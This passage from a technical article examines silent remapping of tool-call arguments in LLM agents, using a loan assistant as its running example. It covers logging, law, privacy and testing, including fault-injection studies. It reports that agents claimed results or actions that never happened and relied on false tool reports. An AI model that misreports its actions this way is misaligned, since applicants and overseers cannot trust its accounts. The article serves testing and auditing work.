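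Suppose a lender refused 600 people last year because they were listed as unemployed, but 12 of them were on unpaid leave. With the fuller record, the lender could find those 12 by reading short phrases. In the ordinary log, all 600 entries look alike, so the lender would have to search old conversations, if it still has them, or contact everyone.

### What OpenTelemetry records

Many developers would rather use a tracing standard than design a log. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its traces consist of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a model call or a tool execution. By default, a trace of the loan case would contain roughly this:

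```text
invoke_agent loan-assistant
├── chat                      model name, token counts
├── execute_tool assess_loan  tool name, call identifier, duration
└── chat                      model name, token counts
```

This records less than an ordinary log, which at least includes the status. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the tool's arguments and result, the messages and the tool definitions all optional, and excludes instructions, messages and model outputs by default. Its reasons are storage costs, regulation and the need to control who can read personal data.

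With all the optional content switched on, the trace covers most of the fuller record:

| Field | In the trace with all content switched on? |
|---|---|
| Source value and location | In the chat history, but nothing marks the relevant words |
| Value written | In the model's output message |
| Value executed | In the tool arguments, if the software records them after repair |
| Change and rule | No |
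| Schema version | No, but the tool definitions contain the list itself |
| Validator result | Only an error type, if the call failed |
| Message to the user | In the last output message |
| Decision identifier | Only if the tool returns one in its result |

The conventions describe the attribute only as "Parameters passed to the tool call", without specifying whether the logged arguments come from before or after a repair. Monitoring code that wraps the tool's function would record the repaired value, while code that reads the model's response would record the original. A developer can check which is logged by sending a value that the harness is known to repair and reading the trace. If the model's output message contains "underemployed" and the tool span contains "unemployed", the trace has both values, and the call identifier connects them.

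Calls to a Model Context Protocol server can leave fewer copies of the input to compare. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), monitoring code for the protocol adds protocol details to an existing tool span instead of creating a duplicate. If a repair happens between the two layers, that span may contain only the original value or only the repaired one. The server can record its own span, which is another reason to log the executed value on the server.

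The conventions are also still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. Greptime, which sells a database for this kind of data, considers the core concepts settled but warns that attribute names may change.

Even a complete trace makes a poor audit record, because operators often keep only a sample of traces to save money. The conventions also allow software to shorten or filter messages, which could remove the applicant's words. The lender should write the fuller record of every decision to its own database and include the trace's identifier. Arize, a monitoring vendor, sets a good example: it always keeps the original OpenTelemetry attributes when it adds versions translated into its own format.

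### What the law requires

None of the laws below mentions silent remapping. The table lists their general duties for a lender that decides on consumer loans automatically:

| Text | Duty | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | The system's provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months. | From 2 December 2027 |
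| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the system monitors it, keeps the logs under its control for at least six months and tells applicants about its use. | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | That organisation explains the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements to a person it seriously affects. | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 5 | Personal data must be accurate and limited to what is necessary, and the organisation must be able to demonstrate this. | Since 25 May 2018 |
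| GDPR, Article 15 | A person can obtain a copy of her data and, for automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic involved. | Since 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects need a legal basis, such as a contract or consent. In those two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. | Since 25 May 2018 |
| US Regulation B, section 1002.9 | A lender that refuses credit gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. | In force |
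| US Regulation B, section 1002.12 | The lender keeps the application and the information it used for 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision. | In force |

The AI Act's dates come from the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

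The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so Article 86 probably gives the loan applicant nothing to enforce yet. The Act also exempts private operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, unless the design later changes significantly. A system launched this year and left unchanged could therefore remain exempt from the logging rules permanently, although replacing its language model might count as a significant change.

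Whether the assistant is high-risk is also arguable. Article 6 exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and recital 53 gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. Converting "on unpaid leave" into a status fits that description. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's economic situation. A lender whose model feeds directly into an automatic credit decision should assume the whole system is high-risk.

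A more specific EU right applies sooner, from 20 November 2026, when national laws under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive must let consumers obtain an explanation and a human review if a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically.

### What the duties imply for a remapped value

Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It lists what the log must contain for remote biometric identification, including the input data that led to a match, but not for credit systems. A lender could therefore argue that the ordinary log complies. The counterargument is that this log is useless for monitoring this fault, because a misclassified applicant looks the same in it as a correctly classified one.

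The GDPR supports the fuller record more strongly. "Unemployed" is inaccurate personal data about the applicant, and Article 5 requires the lender to take every reasonable step to correct or erase such data. That is hard to do without a source value to compare it with. The applicant's right to a copy also helps if she knows to ask for one, because she is the only person who can spot the error in the ordinary log.

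The EU's top court interpreted Article 15 in a case where a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but it may be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result. datenschutz notizen, a German privacy site, quotes the judgment's requirement that the company explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when using the data.

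In the loan case, the procedure actually applied included changing "on unpaid leave" to "unemployed". An explanation that starts from "unemployed" omits that step, so it seems to fall short of what the judgment requires, though this is an inference because the Court wasn't considering a changed input. The lender might also explain that an employed applicant would have got the loan. That would make the refusal more confusing to an applicant who has an employer, but it could also prompt her to challenge the "unemployed" status.

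US law leaves a larger gap. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender's software did consider "unemployed", so the letter could satisfy that wording while being false about the applicant. The commentary also allows a lender that decides mechanically from data entered into a computer to keep only that data. Here that would be the word "unemployed", so a record that follows this rule could fail the reconstruction test. The rule was written with clerks copying forms in mind, and a court might not extend it to a model that interprets free text.

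The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders must give specific, accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents, so a lender should confirm a circular's status before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

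### How much of the message to keep

Keeping the applicant's words can put sensitive data in the log. If an applicant wrote "I am on unpaid leave while I have chemotherapy", the lender would be storing health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most personal data. Data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may hold only the personal data it needs, is a reason not to copy whole conversations into a log that many engineers can read.

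The three words "on unpaid leave" are worth keeping, because deleting them would leave the lender with a false status for her work and nothing to correct it from. A hash, a short code computed from the text, is no substitute, because a reviewer can use it to confirm a phrase they already have but can't recover the words from it.

A workable compromise is to store the short quotation with the decision for as long as the applicant can contest it, and to store the full message separately, where fewer people can read it and it is deleted sooner. OpenTelemetry similarly recommends keeping sensitive production data in external storage, with only a reference in the trace. The decision record has to include the quotation itself, because the location of the source message is useless once the lender has deleted the message.

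The short quotation can omit words that might change the decision, such as "until tomorrow" in "I am on unpaid leave until tomorrow". To reduce this risk, the lender can have the harness store the whole clause and can keep the full message at least until the deadline for complaints has passed. For the staff directory, where a wrong filter does little harm, the operator can delete the source text within days.

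## Testing a system for silent remapping

A silently remapped call looks like a success in ordinary monitoring, so a tester can find it only by sending requests whose correct outcome she already knows. She tests the whole system first, because that catches a remapping wherever it happens. Two narrower tests then check how a server treats values it doesn't recognise and whether anything catches a wrong value once it is in the call.

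### Requests with known source values

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, treats a silent failure as a property of the whole chain from agent to tool. Testing the model alone would miss a fuzzy matcher in the harness, and testing the loan software alone would miss the model's choice of status. The tester therefore needs the real model, prompt, harness and validator, connected to a copy of the lender's software that can't issue loans. The procedure has five steps:

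1. Write requests of the six kinds in the table below.
2. Have someone who knows the lender's definitions write down the acceptable outcome of each request.
3. Send each request through the system, and answer any question from a fixed script.
4. Save the status that the loan software used, the answer to the applicant and the audit record.
5. Score the run.

| Kind | The applicant writes | Acceptable outcome |
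|---|---|---|
| Listed | "I'm self-employed" | self_employed |
| Synonym | "I freelance" | self_employed |
| Typo | "I'm retird" | retired |
| Off-list | "I'm on unpaid leave" | A question or a referral to staff |
| Ambiguous | "I'm on leave" | A question |
| Retired code | "Homemaker", a status the lender has dropped | A question or a referral to staff |

The script matters because a run doesn't end when the system asks a question. The system may ask which status fits, receive the reply "none of these" and submit "employed" anyway. The score should reflect how the run ended:

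| Score | What happened |
|---|---|
| Correct | The tool used a status that means what the applicant wrote. |
| Rejected | The tool didn't run, and the system told the applicant. |
| Asked | The system asked before running the tool and respected the reply. |
| Stated | The tool used a status with a different meaning, and the answer named the change. |
| Silently remapped | The tool used a status with a different meaning, and nothing marked the change. |

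If a change appears only in the log, the tester should count the run separately, because the applicant never sees the log. She should also check the log when the status is correct, because a record without the source value would be useless for investigating the next complaint. If nothing ran and the applicant received no message, the run counts as a separate fault because none of the five scores fits.

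Software can compare the status with the expected one, but a person or a language model must decide whether an answer names the change, and a model needs to know the expected outcome. *Judges Follow the Reference* reports an experiment in which four models judged tool-call arguments in 257 cases. When the judges could see the text containing the correct value, they ranked right values above wrong ones at least 92% of the time. When the researchers moved that text past the end of the judges' input and left a wrong value visible, the figure fell to between 40% and 49%, slightly worse than guessing. It rose above 98% when a separate model, which had read the full history, wrote down the expected value for the judges.

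The people or programs that review the log also need testing, since a reviewer who finds nothing may have missed something. The tester can plant substitutions in copies of clean records and count how many the reviewer finds. A benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) includes a set called SilentSwap, with five substitutions of meaning in each of 100 tasks.

### Counting the results

Suppose the tester sends 100 off-list and 100 listed requests and gets these invented results:

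| Score | Off-list requests | Listed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 92 |
| Rejected | 40 | 1 |
| Asked | 37 | 7 |
| Stated | 9 | 0 |
| Silently remapped | 14 | 0 |

The silent-remapping rate is 14 in 100 off-list requests, and the rate of needless questions is 7 in 100 listed requests. The tester needs both figures because a system that questioned every applicant would never remap silently but would annoy applicants. For a loan, the nine stated changes are also failures if the applicant reads about them only after the decision.

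The practical effect of these rates depends on how common off-list statuses are. If 5% of applicants have one, 1,000 applications include 50 such cases, and the system silently remaps 7 of them. It also asks roughly 67 unnecessary questions across the other 950 applications. At the invented costs used earlier ($6 for a question and $400 for a wrong decision), the questions cost about $400 and the remappings up to $2,800, so this lender should accept more questions if they prevent remappings.

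The 14% is an estimate from a small sample. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%.

A result of zero is even easier to misread. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / n
```

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. When Li and colleagues added the accepted departments to the schema, failures fell to 0 of 89, which still allows a true rate as high as about 3.4%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

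The formula assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of one request aren't independent. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes programming tasks for which an agent submitted a wrong patch in all five runs. The patches were similar because the agent kept misreading the task in the same way. Sending "I'm on unpaid leave" 300 times would therefore show little about how the system handles sabbaticals or zero-hours contracts. Even the 3.4% is too low, because the 89 calls came from only a few task sentences. The tester should use most of her test calls for different situations and wordings, preferably taken from real applications.

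### Probing a server with three calls

If the whole-system test finds a remapping after the call has left the harness, the tester can examine the server directly. SilentProbe, the procedure Li and colleagues used on commercial services, applies metamorphic testing, a software-testing method that checks whether two outputs relate as they should. The tester can use it without knowing the right output for either input. For example, she may not know how many people work in marketing, but "Marketing" and "marketing" should return the same people.

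For each argument, she makes three calls that are otherwise identical:

- Call C leaves the argument out.
- Call A gives it a valid value.
- Call B gives it an altered version of that value.

She then compares the number of results and the identities of the first five rows. In an invented staff directory of 4,000 people, the calls might return the following:

| Call | Department | Results | Verdict |
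|---|---|---|---|
| C | left out | 4,000 | – |
| A | marketing | 310 | – |
| B | Marketing | the same 310 | Normalised |
| B | marketting | 0 | Silent empty |
| B | mktg | the same 4,000 | Silent drop |
| B | market | 45 other people | Silent coercion |
| B | advertising | an error | Honest error |

If B equals A, the server understood the altered value, and if B equals C, the filter did nothing.

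These comparisons can mislead, so the procedure needs several controls. The tester sends call C twice to measure noise, and either allows for small differences or drops a service whose results keep changing. In the study, 42 of 47 repeated calls gave identical results. The tester also needs to confirm that call A works. The researchers dropped 22 of the 135 arguments they probed because the server rejected the supposedly valid value.

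They also excluded the 42 inert arguments mentioned earlier, for which A and C gave the same result. A filter for English-language articles has no effect if every article in the search is in English, and three calls can't distinguish that from a server that always ignores the filter. A broader search can help tell the two cases apart. Li and colleagues looked for always-ignored filters among 19 free-text arguments and found nine that seemed to qualify, but they considered only two conclusive, both in searches with more than 246 million rows. The other seven searches returned between 2 and 50 rows, so a working filter might have had nothing to remove.

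The last control is for throttling, which can produce the same bare error as a bad value. The researchers left four seconds between calls and repeated every call that returned this error.

Testing the loan software requires one more precaution, because the "normalised" verdict assumes that the altered value means the same as the valid one. Suppose the software treats every unknown status as "employed", and the tester uses "employed" as her valid value. Sending "on_unpaid_leave" then gives the same decision, and the result counts as a pass under the rule. She can avoid this mistake by also sending a meaningless string such as "xqz". If the software accepts it and gives the same decision as for "employed", then "employed" is the default for unknown values.

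As the car search showed, the probe can't detect a semantic downgrade, because the downgrade happens when a model writes the values and in the probe the tester writes them. Detecting it requires the whole-system test.

### Injecting one wrong argument

In an injection test, the tester runs a task normally, then runs it again and replaces one argument after the model has written the call but before the tool executes it. The replacement must be wrong but still pass any schema checks. In the loan system, the tester could change "self_employed" to "employed" and see whether the harness stops the call, the model questions the result, or the applicant receives a decision based on the wrong status.

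In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), Gurram ran this experiment with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. The software changed one important argument in the first call of each run, for example by replacing London with Manchester, choosing another patient's identifier or moving a date by 180 days. The model saw only the result of the altered call. This setup resembles remapping by a harness or a server more than a semantic downgrade, because the model's own argument was usually right.

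Each of the 1,085 pairs consists of two runs of the same task by the same model, one with the injection and one without. The pairing matters because agents fail many tasks even without the injection. Here they got 52.4% wrong without it and 74.5% with it. In 286 (55.4%) of the 516 pairs where the agent succeeded without the injection, it failed with it. In 47 pairs the agent succeeded only with the injection, which gives an idea of the ordinary variation between runs. The net increase of 239 failures is 22.0% of all pairs, and Gurram gives a 95% confidence interval of 18.4 to 25.5 percentage points for the effect.

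The 286 runs that went wrong ended in these ways:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never repeated the call with the correct argument | 157 |
| It left out a required call | 48 |
| It declined to answer | 39 |
| It claimed a result or an action that never happened | 27 |
| It reported wrong values | 9 |
| It made only invalid calls | 6 |

In 152 of the 157 runs in the first row, the model had written the correct argument before the software changed it. In 135 of them, the answer also contained values that the correct tool results don't support. The 39 refusals are less harmful, because the user at least knows that something went wrong.

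A small rise in error rate isn't evidence of robustness when a model often executes no tool calls, because an altered argument can do harm only if the call runs. The injection raised the error rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.6 points and that of GPT-4o mini by 2.9, compared with 24.6 to 36.0 points for the other five models. Gemini executed no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with the injection, and it got about 95% of the tasks wrong with or without it. GPT-4o mini executed no call in 95 of its 175 runs.

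The harness caused much of this, because models often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. In the 376 pairs where the run with the injection executed at least one call and made no invalid ones, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram treats this larger effect as descriptive, because selecting runs by what happened after the injection may also select particular tasks.

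A tester should confirm that the altered call ran. Kraishan excluded 226 of 1,920 trials, mostly because the agent never called the tool that was supposed to fail. A single fault-free run is also a poor standard of comparison, because such runs vary. In the same study, two fault-free runs ended in the same state 84.4% of the time for the most consistent model, but only 41.7% for the least consistent models. Three of the four faults would have looked harmful when compared with a single fault-free run, although their results stayed within this variation.

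Gurram's percentages don't describe current systems. The models are old, the tools were simple simulations, and the harness didn't show the models the tools' schemas. Earlier versions of the paper reported a probability of about 0.62 that an error would spread. Gurram has withdrawn that figure because the scoring didn't measure whether errors spread.

Newer models can also carry a false value forward. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 models, injecting faults only into tasks that a model had first solved without one. In one test, an airline tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. The agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. The error spread in all 101, but the agent disregarded evidence it already had in only 17, where it had seen the unchanged reservation before relying on the report. In another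 27 runs the agent saw the unchanged reservation afterwards, and in the other 57 it never did.

Small details of the interface changed the result. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back, reliance on the false report rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. In another test, a tool returned a false date for the flight home, and the agents used it in all 149 runs, even though the outward flight in the same response was enough to show that the date was wrong. This is another reason for the harness, not the model, to compare the status that the loan software used with the one in the call.

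### What simulated tools and final scores miss

Simulated tools work well for injection tests, because the tester supplies the fault and the simulator can recompute the correct result. Gurram's simulator reproduced all 10,396 logged results checked in the study. But simulators are unsuitable for finding out how a real server treats unknown values, because they follow documentation that doesn't cover ignored arguments.

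Li and colleagues make this objection to StableToolBench, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo simulates the tools, and to a successor trained on recorded exchanges with more than 7,000 services. The objection is weaker against the successor, since the recordings may contain some silent failures, but a tester can't know whether they include the ones that matter to her. In the car search, a simulator given only the description "used or new" would probably reject "cpo", which the real service accepts, and a test using it would score the downgrade to "used" as correct. The copy of the lender's software in the whole-system test avoids this problem only if it runs the same code, with the same lists and defaults, as the live version.

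Benchmarks that score only the end of a run can miss silent remapping. If a loan benchmark checks only whether the agent submitted an application and reported the decision, an agent that enters "employed" for the applicant on unpaid leave passes. Comparing the stored status with a reference answer may not help, because a benchmark author who has to choose one of the four statuses for her would probably choose "employed" too. The benchmark would then reward the remapping.

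Reference answers are often wrong or uninformative. Gurram found that the stored sequence of supposedly correct calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks. The stored answers were descriptions such as "Event deleted", so a simple text comparison could pass an answer about the wrong city. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% by that comparison, but 5.6% when Gurram's software checked the calls, their arguments, the resulting records and the values in the answer. The injected errors appeared to raise accuracy by 3.2 points under the text comparison. They lowered it by 2.5 points according to a panel of three language models, and by 22.0 points under the full check.

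*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) compared the verdicts of four tool-calling benchmarks with those of human experts and found 92 disagreements in 496 tasks. In one, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without returning anything. The benchmark passed the run because it expected the database to stay unchanged. Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend separate scores for the tool call, the task and the outcome. To detect silent remapping, the tool-call score has to include a check of the argument against the source value, because a remapped value such as "employed" is still a valid argument to the right tool.

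### When to run the tests again

A passing result applies only to the tested combination of model, schema, harness and server. In Gurram's study, changing the harness alone changed the results substantially. The open model Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in the study's harness and in 93.5% through its native function-calling interface. GPT-4o mini's accuracy without injected errors rose from 28.2% to 54.5% when the harness included the tools' schemas.

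| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Model or prompt | The whole-system test and the injection test |
| Schema or definitions | The whole-system test, after updating the expected outcomes |
| Harness, including repairs, retries and strict mode | The whole-system test and the injection test |
| Server or its list of values | The server probe, then the whole-system test |

An outside vendor may change its server without notice, so the lender should also run the probe on a schedule. A provider can update a model without changing its name, which is a reason to fix the model version where the provider allows it.

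Small changes in a score may be noise. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one benchmark 23 times with the same setup and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread came from the agent and part from a language model that wrote new scoring criteria for each run. The lender can remove the variation from scoring criteria by keeping its expected outcomes fixed. To compare two versions of its system, it should send both the same requests several times and look at the requests whose scores changed. If the new version asks three fewer needless questions but silently remaps two statuses that the old one referred to staff, the average score improves even though the system gets worse for those two applicants.
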